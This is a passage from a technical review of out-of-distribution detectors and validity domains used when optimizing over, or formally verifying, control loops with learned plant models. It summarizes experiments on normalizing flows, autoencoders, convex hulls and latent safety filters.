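A proof over a flow's accepted set is useful only if that set matches the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues test this by passing real images through the flow and comparing the resulting latent points with the flow's assumed latent distribution.

The norm test uses only distance from the centre. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions of that distance. For the digit zero the gap was 0.0375, so at any radius the share of images inside differed from the predicted share by at most 3.75 percentage points. A set meant to contain 95% of the images would contain between about 91% and 99% of this sample. The p-value was 0.152, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the test found no significant mismatch. The other digits gave similar results, although some failed the acceptance criterion.

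However, the norm test checks only how far the data lie from the centre, not in which direction. Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and a disc around the centre contains 95% of the data, as intended, but all of the data lie to the right of the centre. The data pass the norm test, but the left half of the disc still counts as high-density, so a solver will search it although it contains no data.

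The radiality tests test for such gaps. The first checks whether each latent coordinate is positive about as often as it is negative. Only about half of the 784 coordinates passed, even with a strict correction for the number of tests. The second removes the signs and lengths of the latent points and checks whether the remaining directions are spread evenly. Its p-value was so small that the computer rounded it to zero.

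Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the learned sets contain the true high-density sets very well but probably also include some unfamiliar inputs. The radiality tests support the claim about unfamiliar inputs. The claim about containing the high-density sets is less certain, because the norm test shows only that a set contains about the right share of the images, and those images may not be the most typical ones.

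Accepting unfamiliar inputs does little harm in their application, because the classifier being verified is the one that people will use. A proof that also covers some strange images is stronger than necessary. But with a learned plant model, a detector that accepts too many inputs could make the proof false.

A flow over five numbers should be much easier to fit than one over 784 pixels. Engineers could run the same tests on recorded transitions before using the flow in a query. A failed radiality test would be a good reason not to rely on the flow.

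### Why optimizers find a model's errors

Suppose a trained model predicts f̂(v) = f(v) + e(v), where f is the true function and e is the error. An optimizer that minimizes f̂ tends to select points where f is low, e is strongly negative, or both. If 10,000 candidates all have a true value of 0, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the candidate with the lowest prediction will typically have an error of about −0.4. That is nearly four standard deviations below the mean, even though the model is unbiased on average.

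Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a wine's quality score from measurements such as acidity and pH, then searched for the combination with the best predicted score. In the data, wines with more acid have a lower pH, as chemistry requires. The optimizer's solution violated this relationship. Adding a validity domain brought the solution back near the recorded wines.

A solver working on a safety query searches in much the same way, and a single large enough error toward the unsafe set produces a spurious violation. Shi and colleagues describe neural network verification as closely related because both kinds of search often use mixed-integer programs built from trained networks.

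### How much validity domains reduce the error

Schweidtmann and colleagues compared a one-class support vector machine with the convex hull on eight two-dimensional datasets. For each dataset they trained a small neural network to approximate a known function with several peaks and valleys. They then minimized the network's prediction within each validity domain and measured the network's error at the solution.

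| Shape of the data | Error with convex hull | Error with support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Banana | 8.52 | 0.11 |
| Two circles | 3.65 | 0.01 |
| Box | 2.14 | 0.07 |
| Box with a hole | 1.65 | 0.70 |
| Circle with a hole | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two ovals | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Oval | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Second box | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the banana case, the optimizer chose a point in the empty part of the hull. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value is about 3.3. The result for the first box is more surprising, because a box has no empty interior. Schweidtmann and colleagues attribute it to noise, since a few outliers stretch the hull, whereas the support vector machine can leave them out.

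Their topological check finds no hole or gap in either dataset, so their own procedure would choose the convex hull for both.

With the support vector machine, each problem took between 0.19 and 0.75 seconds using the compact formulation and their own solver, MAiNGO, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 seconds for the convex hull. The formulation with a separate variable for every distance and exponential took between 140 seconds and the 1,000-second limit. These times are relevant to verification because MAiNGO searches the whole domain and proves that its solution is optimal within a small tolerance, but the problems had only two inputs and at most 103 support vectors.

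Schweidtmann and colleagues also tried one control problem, controlling a unit that recovers sulfur from refinery gases. Two networks predict the remaining concentrations of two sulfur compounds from 20 inputs, the current and earlier values of five gas and air flows. The training data came from about 10,000 records of a plant in Italy. The optimizer chose the current value of one air flow, with the other 19 inputs fixed. In 0.33 seconds, it found a value for which the networks predict almost exactly the desired ratio of the two compounds. The researchers had no physical model of the plant, so they couldn't study how the controller would perform in a closed loop.

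Shi and colleagues compared six kinds of validity domain on seven benchmark functions: the convex hull, a one-class support vector machine, distance from the data's principal components, an isolation forest, Mahalanobis distance (which accounts for correlations in the data) and distance to the nearest training points. They report that the isolation forest outperformed all earlier approaches in solution quality and computing time.

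When Zhu and Burer tested the isolation forest again, the results were less favourable. They used the same test method but compared the forest with a new domain, the extended convex hull. This is the convex hull of the training inputs with their observed outputs attached. The optimizer may choose an input v only if some weighted average of these extended points gives both v and the model's prediction at v.

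Zhu and Burer illustrate this with the function (x − 1.75)², sampled at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The straight line fitted to these points is f̂(x) = 0.5x − 0.406. Over the ordinary hull, the line's lowest prediction is 0.09, at x = 1, where the true value is 0.56. No average of the samples gives both x = 1 and an output of 0.09, so the extended hull excludes this solution. The new optimum is near x = 1.37, where the line gives 0.28 and the true value is 0.14, which reduces the error from 0.47 to 0.14.

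The 37,800 experiments covered seven benchmark functions of 2 to 10 variables, three types of model, and different sample sizes, noise levels and sampling methods. The table shows the median error of the model at the chosen solution when the samples were spread evenly. Errors are scaled so that 1 is the error when the optimizer used a simple box around the data.

| Function | Convex hull | Isolation forest | Extended hull |
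|---|---|---|---|
| Beale | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Griewank | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Peaks | 1.00 | 1.47 | 1.02 |
| Powell | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Qing | 0.61 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| Quintic | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Rastrigin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The isolation forest had a lower error than the ordinary hull on only three of the seven functions, and a higher error than the box on two. But it had the smallest median distance to the true optimum on four functions. That distance matters when looking for the best design, but the model's error at the chosen point is more relevant to verification.

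The isolation forest was also slow on other problems. Zhu and Burer left it out of their experiments on a function of 20 variables because a single experiment could take more than 30 minutes. In another test with 5 and 10 variables, it took hours, while the other domains took seconds. The extended hull still worked well in 20 dimensions, where its median error was 0.01 times the box's, compared with 0.09 times the box's for the ordinary hull.

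Loosening the domain often brought much of the error back. Zhu and Burer enlarged the extended hull by 5% and then 10% of the search region's diameter. On the Beale function, the relative error rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and then to 0.99, almost eliminating the advantage over the box. On Powell, it rose from 0.09 to 0.44 and then to 0.86. On Qing, however, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.31 at the first enlargement. The margin plays the same role as a detector's threshold, and on most of these functions the optimizer used the extra room even when the margin was small.

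When the true function is unknown, engineers can check only whether a solution looks plausible. Zhu and Burer optimized avocado prices for eight US regions in a single week outside the peak season. With no validity domain except a price cap of $2, the model predicted a profit of $45.8 million. The predicted profit fell to $39.5 million with a box, $38.0 million with the ordinary hull and $32.5 million with the extended hull. The $45.8 million figure is hard to believe because average weekly *revenue* outside the peak season was only $31.1 million in the historical data.

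### Where the comparison with verification ends

These optimization problems evaluate the trained model at a single chosen point, whereas a control query evaluates it at every step, and each error affects the next input. Under the earlier law x′ = 1.5x, an error of up to ε per step can grow to about 113ε after ten steps. Even if a validity domain reduced the model's error tenfold, the accumulated error could still be more than 11ε.

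The optimizer can also move its solution to a safer part of the domain, whereas only the starting state of a trajectory is free.

Reducing an error also differs from bounding it. The extended hull had a lower error than the ordinary hull in more than 60% of Zhu and Burer's experiments. In some of the others its error was many times larger, though usually no more than 100 times. A method that helps in most cases is useful to a manufacturer, who can try the proposed setting and measure the result. A safety proof needs a bound on the error over the whole accepted set, and none of these experiments provides one.

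Most of the experiments also concern predictions that are too good to be true. In a safety query where the optimizer searches for danger, these correspond to spurious violations. A false proof is closer to what Zhu and Burer call a feasibility error, where a solution satisfies a learned constraint but violates the true one. They measured this error on a problem whose true constraint was that a vector's length must not exceed 1. With five variables, the median violation under the ordinary hull was 90% of that under the box, and the median under the extended hull was zero. They concede that this is perhaps not surprising, because they had built the extended hull only from samples that met the constraint. When they included the other samples, the trend was the same. In a pricing problem, the median violation relative to the box's was 99% for the ordinary hull, 66% for the isolation forest and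 11% for the extended hull.

The extended hull could be applied to a plant model by requiring each predicted transition (x, u, x′) to lie in the hull of the recorded transitions. This would be risky in a safety query. Suppose every recorded next state is below 2 and the unsafe set begins at 2. Every weighted average of the recorded next states is then also below 2, so if the constraint applies to the transition that would enter the unsafe set, the safety query has no solution, whatever the plant model predicts and the controller does. Only the exit query could reveal the danger, by finding a trajectory whose next predicted transition lies outside the hull.

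## Experiments with detectors in control loops

A narrow literature search found no study that puts a detector and a learned plant model into one formal query over several time steps, though one may exist. The closest is *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a learned plant model and keeps its predictions inside a detector's accepted set at every step, but does this in a planner and gives a statistical guarantee. Formal proofs exist for loops that have only one of the two parts: a learned model of what a camera sees, with known equations for the plant, or a neural plant model without a detector.

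### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, verified a controller that steers an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) A neural network takes an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

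Very few of the possible 128-pixel images look like a runway, so a solver that searched all of them would mostly find irrelevant violations. Katz and colleagues therefore trained a generator that produces an image from p, θ and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images with the same p and θ, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. The training data were 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of runway. A convolutional network learned to produce realistic images, and a smaller ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, then learned to imitate it. Joining the generator to the controller's network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

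This is a generator prefix applied at every step of a loop. In the earlier discussion of generators, the controller and the plant model determined everything after the starting state. Here the state doesn't determine the image, so the latent variables remain free at each step.

Katz and colleagues did not unroll the loop. They divided the two-dimensional state space into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver found the smallest and largest steering angles that the controller could choose, for any state in the cell and any allowed latent values. The plant follows two known equations,

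p ← p + vΔt sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed, Δt is the time step and L is the distance between the front and back wheels. Since sine and tangent both increase over the relevant range, the extreme values of θ and φ give a box that contains every possible next state. Each cell that overlaps this box counts as a possible successor. A cell is then safe if no chain of successors leads off the runway.

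The runway extends 10 metres to either side of the centreline. The proof covers every starting position on the runway if the heading error is reasonably small. It is inconclusive for cells near the edge where the aircraft points outward. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees, the reachable states shrink to a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds of taxiing and stay there. Katz and colleagues do not report the computing time or the size of the controller's network.

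The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To test for gaps, Katz and colleagues used a solver to find the generated image closest to each training image. In this test, another small generator seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have left out much of what the camera sees. They also narrowed the range of each latent variable in the better generator from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the edge often produced images with visible flaws. This removes 36% of the latent square, although they report that it had little effect on how well the generator matched the training images.

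Their test checks for missing images but does not check whether images are unrealistic. As in the VeriFlow experiments, unrealistic images do little harm here because the plant equations hold whatever the camera shows. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a detector can identify where a learned plant model is reliable.

The cell method could still handle both. For each cell, a solver would bound the learned model's next state and the detector's score, and any cell that might contain a pair the detector rejects would count as unsafe. This would answer the safety query and the exit query together without unrolling. However, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and four variables at the same resolution would need about 268 million.

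### Neural plant models without a detector

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that a mixed-integer program can encode the exact verification problem for a loop with a ReLU controller, but that researchers often use over-approximations because computing power is limited. Wu and colleagues used over-approximations for five loops in which both the controller and the plant model are neural networks. Their results give a baseline size for the queries to which an engineer would add a detector.

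| Task | State variables | ReLUs in the plant model | Steps verified | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 16 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 20 | 50 | 13 |
| Drone in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 14 |
| Drone in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 12 | 50 | 8 |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 32 | 15 | 4 |

The last column gives the longest horizon that Wu and colleagues could verify for controllers from five existing methods of safe reinforcement learning.

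These plant models are so small that even a small detector would add more ReLUs to the query than they do. The 64-ReLU autoencoder from the earlier count is at least twice the size of any of them. For lane following, 80 copies of the plant model contain 1,280 ReLUs, and 80 copies of the autoencoder would add 5,120.

The long horizons are largely due to how Wu and colleagues trained the controllers. They lengthened the horizon step by step and penalized the controller whenever the verifier's bounds on the reachable states overlapped the unsafe set. Where one controller didn't cover every starting state, they trained others for the rest. The drone with fixed obstacles needed four controllers. For the three-dimensional drone, a single controller was provably safe for 15 steps from only 74.7% of the initial set.

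In the drone task with moving obstacles, all five existing methods produced controllers that were safe in more than 99% of the tests, but none could be verified beyond eight steps. An engineer who adds a detector should therefore expect to retrain the controller. The training penalty could include an upper bound on the detector's score, so that the controller also learns to stay in the accepted set. Wu and colleagues had no detector and did not try this.

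They also avoided very deep networks by cutting the horizon into segments. The verifier encloses the states at the end of one segment in a box and starts the next segment from that box. In a timing test with a 20-step horizon on the planar drone, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training from 152 seconds to 20. The boxes would also suit an exit query, because if the upper bound on the detector's score over a box is at most τ, no trajectory leaves the accepted set at that step. But the boxes are over-approximations, so a higher bound leaves the check inconclusive.

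All five plant models approximate dynamics that people already know how to write down, so the proofs didn't depend on recordings with gaps.

### Uncertainty thresholds in learned reachability

The robots that Seo and colleagues control do depend on such recordings. Their learned plant model predicts a *latent state* z, a compressed code for what the cameras show. A *reachability analysis* then works out from which states the robot can still avoid failure. It uses a margin ℓ(z), which is negative when the robot has failed, and a value function V that satisfies

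V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_u V(f(z, u))}.

V(z) is the worst margin the robot will encounter if it always chooses the best action. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

To count rejected transitions as failures, Seo and colleagues replace ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), λ(τ − s)},

where s is the score of the transition that led to z and λ is a positive constant. While the robot runs, a safety filter checks the value of the predicted next state and replaces the planned action with a fallback if the value is too low.

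In one set of tests, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. In another, a real arm played Jenga. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, and the filter had to intervene in time. The table shows how often each task ended in failure.

| Test | No filter | Filter without detector | Filter with detector |
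|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, reinforcement-learning controller | 41% | 30% | 20% |
| Blocks of varied size, weight and friction, same controller | 52% | 49% | 22% |
| Blocks, imitation-learning controller | 44% | 51% | 15% |
| Varied blocks, imitation-learning controller | 58% | 62% | 31% |
| Jenga | 100% when recorded | 82% | 8% |

The filter without a detector made the imitation-learning controller perform worse overall. Seo and colleagues find that such a filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its fallback may choose them.

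Part of the improvement with the detector comes from runs in which the arm does not finish the task. In the first test, the detector raised the share of actions that the filter replaced from 7% to 38%, and the arm ran out of time in 8% of runs instead of 1%. With the imitation-learning controller on ordinary blocks, the arm ran out of time in 28% of runs, compared with 4% without a filter, and safe completions rose only from 52% to 57%.

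Seo and colleagues also tried a normalizing flow, which did worse than the disagreement score. On the simulated car, the safety monitor based on the flow detected 88% of unsafe states, compared with 95% for the disagreement score, and the car stayed safe in 77% of runs, compared with 97%. When the flow scored only the latent state, without the control, the monitor detected only 56% of unsafe states. This is direct evidence for scoring states and controls together. The flow's poor result may not carry over to small systems, because Seo and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of estimating density in a high-dimensional latent space.

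The detector mattered less when there was more data. In another version of the car task, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 safe trajectories with different numbers of random ones, some of which ended in failure. When there were 50 random trajectories, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 93% with the detector and 84% without it. When there were 500 or more, it was 97% in both cases.

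The only guarantee is the limit on false rejections. For Jenga, it rests on 30 held-out trajectories.

### Why a learned value function is not a proof

A function V that satisfied the equation exactly at every state would prove safety for the learned model. If V(z) is at least 0, then the margin at z is at least 0 and some action leads to another state where V is at least 0. The same argument applies to that state, and so on forever.

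A learned value function satisfies the equation only approximately, because training reduces just the average mismatch over sampled transitions. A small error at a critical state is enough to invalidate the argument. Suppose the plant follows x′ = 1.5x + u, the control u lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the plant fails when |x| exceeds 1. The controller can prevent failure indefinitely only if |x| ≤ 0.6. Without control, the state would move from 0.6 to 0.9, and the strongest control just brings it back to 0.6.

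Suppose training puts the boundary slightly too far out, so that the learned function is V̂(x) = 0.7 − |x|. The filter uses only the sign of V̂, which is positive at x = 0.65, so it treats that state as safe. But even with the strongest control at every step, the state moves from 0.65 to 0.675, 0.71, 0.77, 0.85, 0.98 and 1.17. If the learned boundary were at 0.601 instead, only one in a thousand states sampled evenly between −1 and 1 would be misclassified, and an ordinary test could easily miss the error.

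The fallback policy increases the risk because it is trained to maximize predicted value, so it exploits the value function's errors as an optimizer would.

A solver could turn V̂ into a proof about the learned model by checking every state where V̂ ≥ 0. For each one, it would have to show that the margin is nonnegative, the detector accepts the fallback's action, and that action leads to another state where V̂ ≥ 0. This check needs only one copy of the plant model, as does the check that an accepted set is invariant. In the example, the solver could return the counterexample x = 0.69, where V̂ is positive but the best next state, 0.735, has negative V̂.

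This query would be enormous for Seo and colleagues' robot arms. The latent state has 1,536 entries, and the networks that compute the detector's score have about 54,000 hidden units. The score also contains exponentials and logarithms.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour. It classes latent safety filters as "model-intrinsic", meaning that their signal describes the model itself and is only indirectly related to how well the robot performs. According to the survey, formal methods can give stronger guarantees, but only when the assumptions about the dynamics are accurate.

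### A detector that switches to a simpler model

A controller can depend less on a learned model if it stops using the model when the detector raises an alarm. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, apply this approach to a car that must avoid pedestrians. The equations for the car are known, and several small networks predict where a pedestrian will walk. When the networks' predictions differ too much, the controller stops using them and avoids every place the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed.

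In simulations based on real pedestrian data, Contreras and colleagues changed some trajectories so that the pedestrian ran straight at the car. The controller avoided every collision, and the car still reached its goal in most runs.

After the switch, the safety argument depends on the speed limit and the car's equations, not on the learned predictions. Seo and colleagues' fallback lacks this independence because it comes from the same learned plant model as the filter. Before the switch, however, the car relies on the detector to flag unfamiliar behaviour in time, and the calibration limits only false alarms, to about 4% in one test.

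### Calibrated error bounds along a plan

*Pixels to Proofs* adds a bound on the plant model's error. Nath and colleagues compress camera images into a latent state with 10 or 24 entries for the tasks in which they tested safety. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units predicts the next latent state. On held-out transitions, they measure the prediction error e and enclose most of the errors in an ellipsoid,

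eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ q,

where Σ describes the shape of the errors and calibration sets q. The ellipsoid plays the role of the error bound ε in a formal proof, but it covers only a chosen share of transitions rather than every accepted pair.

Their detector uses a similar formula,

s(z) = (z − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(z − μ) ≤ τ,

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of the latent states in the data. This is the negated log density of a Gaussian, up to scaling and a constant. The threshold accepts 90% of held-out states. The constraint is convex and quadratic, so it is simpler than most of the detectors described earlier, but it ignores the control.

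For each candidate plan, the planner computes a *tube*, a set of states around the plan that allows for errors inside the ellipsoid at every step. The whole tube must avoid the unsafe set and stay in the accepted set. The second requirement serves the same purpose as the exit query.

Nath and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with about 35 runs for each entry in the table. A two-joint arm had to avoid certain folded poses, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and two arms had to carry a rope over an obstacle. The middle columns show results for planners that try to avoid the unsafe set but don't allow for prediction errors.

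| Task | Error bound and detector | Detector only | Neither | No safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-joint arm | 100% safe | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Cube | 94% | 31% | 25% | 0% |
| Rope | 100% | 69% | 78% | 54% |

The detector made little difference on its own. It added two safe runs out of 36 on the cube task and lost three on the rope task, and both changes could easily be chance. The large gains came when the planner also used a bound on prediction error. No run used the bound without the detector, so it is unclear whether the bound would work as well alone. The full method took at most about 10% more time per step than the planners without an error bound.

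Nath and colleagues also tested an earlier kind of latent safety filter, which has a learned value function but no detector. It was safe in 37% of runs on the rope task, fewer than with no safety constraint, and in none on the cube task.

The formal result is that the real latent state stays in the tube for all T steps of a plan with probability at least 1 − δ. Calibration makes the chance of an error outside the ellipsoid at most δ/T per step, and adding these chances over T steps gives δ. The argument needs several assumptions:

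- The transitions during operation have to be statistically like those in the calibration data. These came from demonstrations, whereas the planner chooses its own actions. The detector is meant to keep the two alike, but it doesn't check the controls.
- The tube follows a linear approximation of the plant model around the plan. The theorem assumes that the controller is correct for this linear version, and its proof makes no allowance for the approximation error.
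- The unsafe set comes from a trained classifier with its own calibration, and the theorem doesn't cover the classifier's mistakes.

The allowed failure probabilities are also high for a safety guarantee. Nath and colleagues set the calibration level to 0.1 for the two-joint arm and the cube and to 0.4 for the rope. If these figures apply to a whole plan, the guaranteed probability of safety for the rope is only 60%, although every test run was safe. If they apply to each step, the guaranteed probability is at least 50% for the arm's five-step plans, and there is no guarantee for the ten-step plans of the other two tasks. In either case, the guarantee covers a single plan, and the controller makes a new plan at every step.

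## Proofs and tests that detectors accept unfamiliar inputs

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is an average over test inputs, so it poorly predicts how a detector will perform in a verification query. A solver searches every accepted pair the controller can reach, and a single region of wrongly accepted pairs is enough to produce a spurious counterexample.

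Testing can miss such a region even when it is fairly large. Suppose pairs have five entries, and the detector wrongly accepts a cube whose sides cover 6.3% of the range of each entry. The cube fills about a millionth of the space, so 10,000 random test inputs have a 99% chance of missing it, and the AUROC would hardly change. If the cube contains a violation, a complete solver that finishes its search can't miss it.

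An unrolled query gives some protection because only the starting state is free, so the solver must find one from which the controller and the plant model lead into the cube. Checking that the accepted set is invariant gives less protection because the solver can start from any state where the detector accepts the controller's action.

### Autoencoders can rebuild points far from the data

An autoencoder detector relies on unfamiliar inputs being hard to rebuild. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that this fails for linear autoencoders, whose encoder and decoder are just matrices. At its training optimum, a linear autoencoder projects every input onto a flat subspace, the one that principal component analysis would choose. Let the columns of V be perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace. For centred data, the reconstruction of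 an input a, written as a row, is aVVᵀ. Every point in the subspace has the form a = cVᵀ for some code c, and VᵀV is the identity matrix, so

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a.

The error is zero for every c, however large. By Pythagoras' theorem, the point a is at least as far from each training point as it is from that training point's projection. We can therefore start at the edge of the projected data and move a outward within the subspace until it is as far as we like from every training point, while the error stays at zero.

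For example, suppose the recorded pairs lie on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The small autoencoder from the earlier examples, without its ReLU, rebuilds each pair as (c, c) with c = (x + u)/2. The pair (100, 100) has a reconstruction error of zero, although it is 140 units from the nearest recording. The pair (0.6, 0.4) is 0.14 units from a recording but has an L∞ error of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, the detector rejects the nearby pair and accepts the distant one.

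Adding ReLUs doesn't necessarily help. Bouman and Heskes point out that a simple ReLU autoencoder can learn the same weights on diagonal data, plus a bias that keeps the ReLU active. They also suggest a more general reason, which is that no further ReLUs switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network becomes linear there. A ReLU plant model also becomes linear far from its data, so the detector may accept pairs in the same regions where the plant model is only extrapolating linearly.

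Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders on two-dimensional datasets with one cluster, two clusters or a banana shape. With ReLUs and a single cluster, the autoencoder reconstructed points in an area well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area that the data occupied. The banana-shaped data produced even larger areas like this. Sigmoid networks extrapolated better because sigmoids level off at extreme inputs. But when the data had two clusters, the sigmoid network also reconstructed a strip between them better than it reconstructed many of the training points.

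An engineer can exclude the distant points by adding a box around the recordings to the acceptance constraint, which takes only two linear inequalities per entry. However, the box doesn't exclude points between clusters that the detector wrongly accepts.

The same problem occurs with images. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points across the plane of codes into images and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on each image. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training digit was 8.47. In another test, with the digits 0 and 1, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training digits. In both tests, any error threshold that accepts even one training digit also accepts the unfamiliar image.

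Whether the failures appeared depended on the choice of digits and on the random seed that set the initial weights, and some low-error regions disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Good results for one trained autoencoder are therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same design and data. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching each trained autoencoder for unfamiliar inputs that it reconstructs well, using gradient-based optimization when the latent space is too large to scan. Such a search can find false acceptances, but proving that there are none would require a certified bound.

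### Combinations of familiar inputs

Gaps within the range of the data are a particular problem for pairs of states and controls. Suppose an engineer records a machine coasting without control from many states, and also tries many controls at state 0. The recorded pairs of state x and control u lie on two lines, u = 0 and x = 0. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both lines must also reconstruct every sum of a point on one and a point on the other. These sums cover the whole plane, including full control at an extreme state, which nobody recorded.

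Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call this failure "join blindness". They prove that every linear autoencoder that reconstructs all the familiar data has it. A nonlinear autoencoder can avoid it, but nothing in ordinary training favors this. They also use join blindness to explain how an autoencoder trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7 could reconstruct a 1. An autoencoder with too little capacity can instead reject familiar inputs, because it keeps only what the groups of familiar data have in common.

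To fix this, Yamaç and colleagues also train the autoencoder on altered copies of familiar inputs. The reconstruction has to be close to the original input and at least a certain distance from the altered copy. They report better detection on standard benchmarks, but their guarantee applies only near the alterations they sampled during training, so a solver could still find a false acceptance elsewhere.

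Yoon and colleagues instead use a sampler to find inputs that the autoencoder already rebuilds well, and train it to rebuild them badly unless they resemble the data. This works only if the sampler finds every region where such inputs lie. In a two-dimensional test with eight clusters, a sampler that always started at the training data missed a false peak in the middle. With a sampler that started from decoder outputs, this peak did not remain. Both remedies reduce false acceptances without ruling them out.

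### When the data fill their space

An autoencoder detects unfamiliar inputs because its code is too short to describe every possible input. Images suit this approach, since even a long code is much shorter than a list of pixels. A state-control pair may have only five entries, four for the state and one for the control, and a shorter code may not exist.

Whether an autoencoder's error is larger for unfamiliar pairs of state and control depends on how engineers collected the data. If a fixed controller chose every control, the recorded pairs lie on a four-dimensional surface, so a code of four numbers can describe them all, and pairs with other controls will tend to have larger errors. But if the engineers varied the controls at random, the pairs may fill all five dimensions. An autoencoder with five code numbers can then copy any input, so it accepts everything. With four, it loses information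 even about familiar pairs, so the error threshold has to be high to accept them.

A plant model needs varied controls to learn how the control affects the state. The data that make the plant model most reliable can therefore leave an autoencoder with no pattern to learn. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for reinforcement learning, includes autoencoders that score states or transitions. It warns that expressive autoencoders can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs with low error, so their scores should not be read as calibrated probabilities.

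### Flows and unfamiliar images

Normalizing flows don't need a bottleneck, and because a density must integrate to 1, they can't give every input a high density. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that flows can still assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density, new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Over the 3,072 numbers in each image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. Any threshold that accepted most CIFAR-10 images would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

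Nalisnick and colleagues also tested a version of Glow whose determinant was the same for every input, as in VeriFlow and other uniformly scaling flows. The house numbers still had higher densities. A constant determinant makes a flow easier to encode but doesn't prevent this failure.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the problem to the coupling layers, which raise the density by predicting some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels in most photographs have similar colours, so a layer can predict well without learning what the picture shows. A flow trained on clothing could also predict the pixels of handwritten digits. Flows trained explicitly to separate two datasets could do so, which suggests that the fault lies in ordinary training rather than a lack of capacity. A list of five physical measurements doesn't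 offer this shortcut, although measurements can also be strongly correlated.

Recent tests on images and sound still find the failure. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed it in flows for speech synthesis. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found it again with Glow and house numbers. They explain it with a formula for the average difference in log density between familiar data from a distribution P and unfamiliar data from a distribution Q:

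KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where p is the flow's density, KL measures how badly p fits each distribution, and H is entropy, a measure of spread. If the flow fits P perfectly, the second term is zero. The whole expression can still be negative when the familiar data are much more spread out than the unfamiliar data.

A Gaussian example shows how this depends on dimension. Suppose each entry of the familiar data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the unfamiliar inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of only 0.1. Even under the true density of the familiar data, the log density of the unfamiliar inputs is higher by about 0.5 per entry on average. The total difference is about 2.5 for inputs with five entries and more than 1,500 for an image with 3,072 entries.

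In five dimensions this may be harmless, because about 4% of the familiar data lie within a distance of 1 from the centre and a plant model would have had examples there. In 3,072 dimensions, a typical familiar point is about 55 from the centre and practically none lie near it, so the centre is one of the least familiar points even though the density is highest there.

Kim and Yoon reversed the failure by adding a little noise to the house numbers, which increased their entropy. In another test, they gave the flow noise instead of the image, and made the noise stronger for images that were less similar to the training data, as measured by a separate network. The flow detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as when it also received the image. So in these tests, the flow's density depended mainly on the amount of variation in the input and hardly at all on its content.

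### The same data in different units

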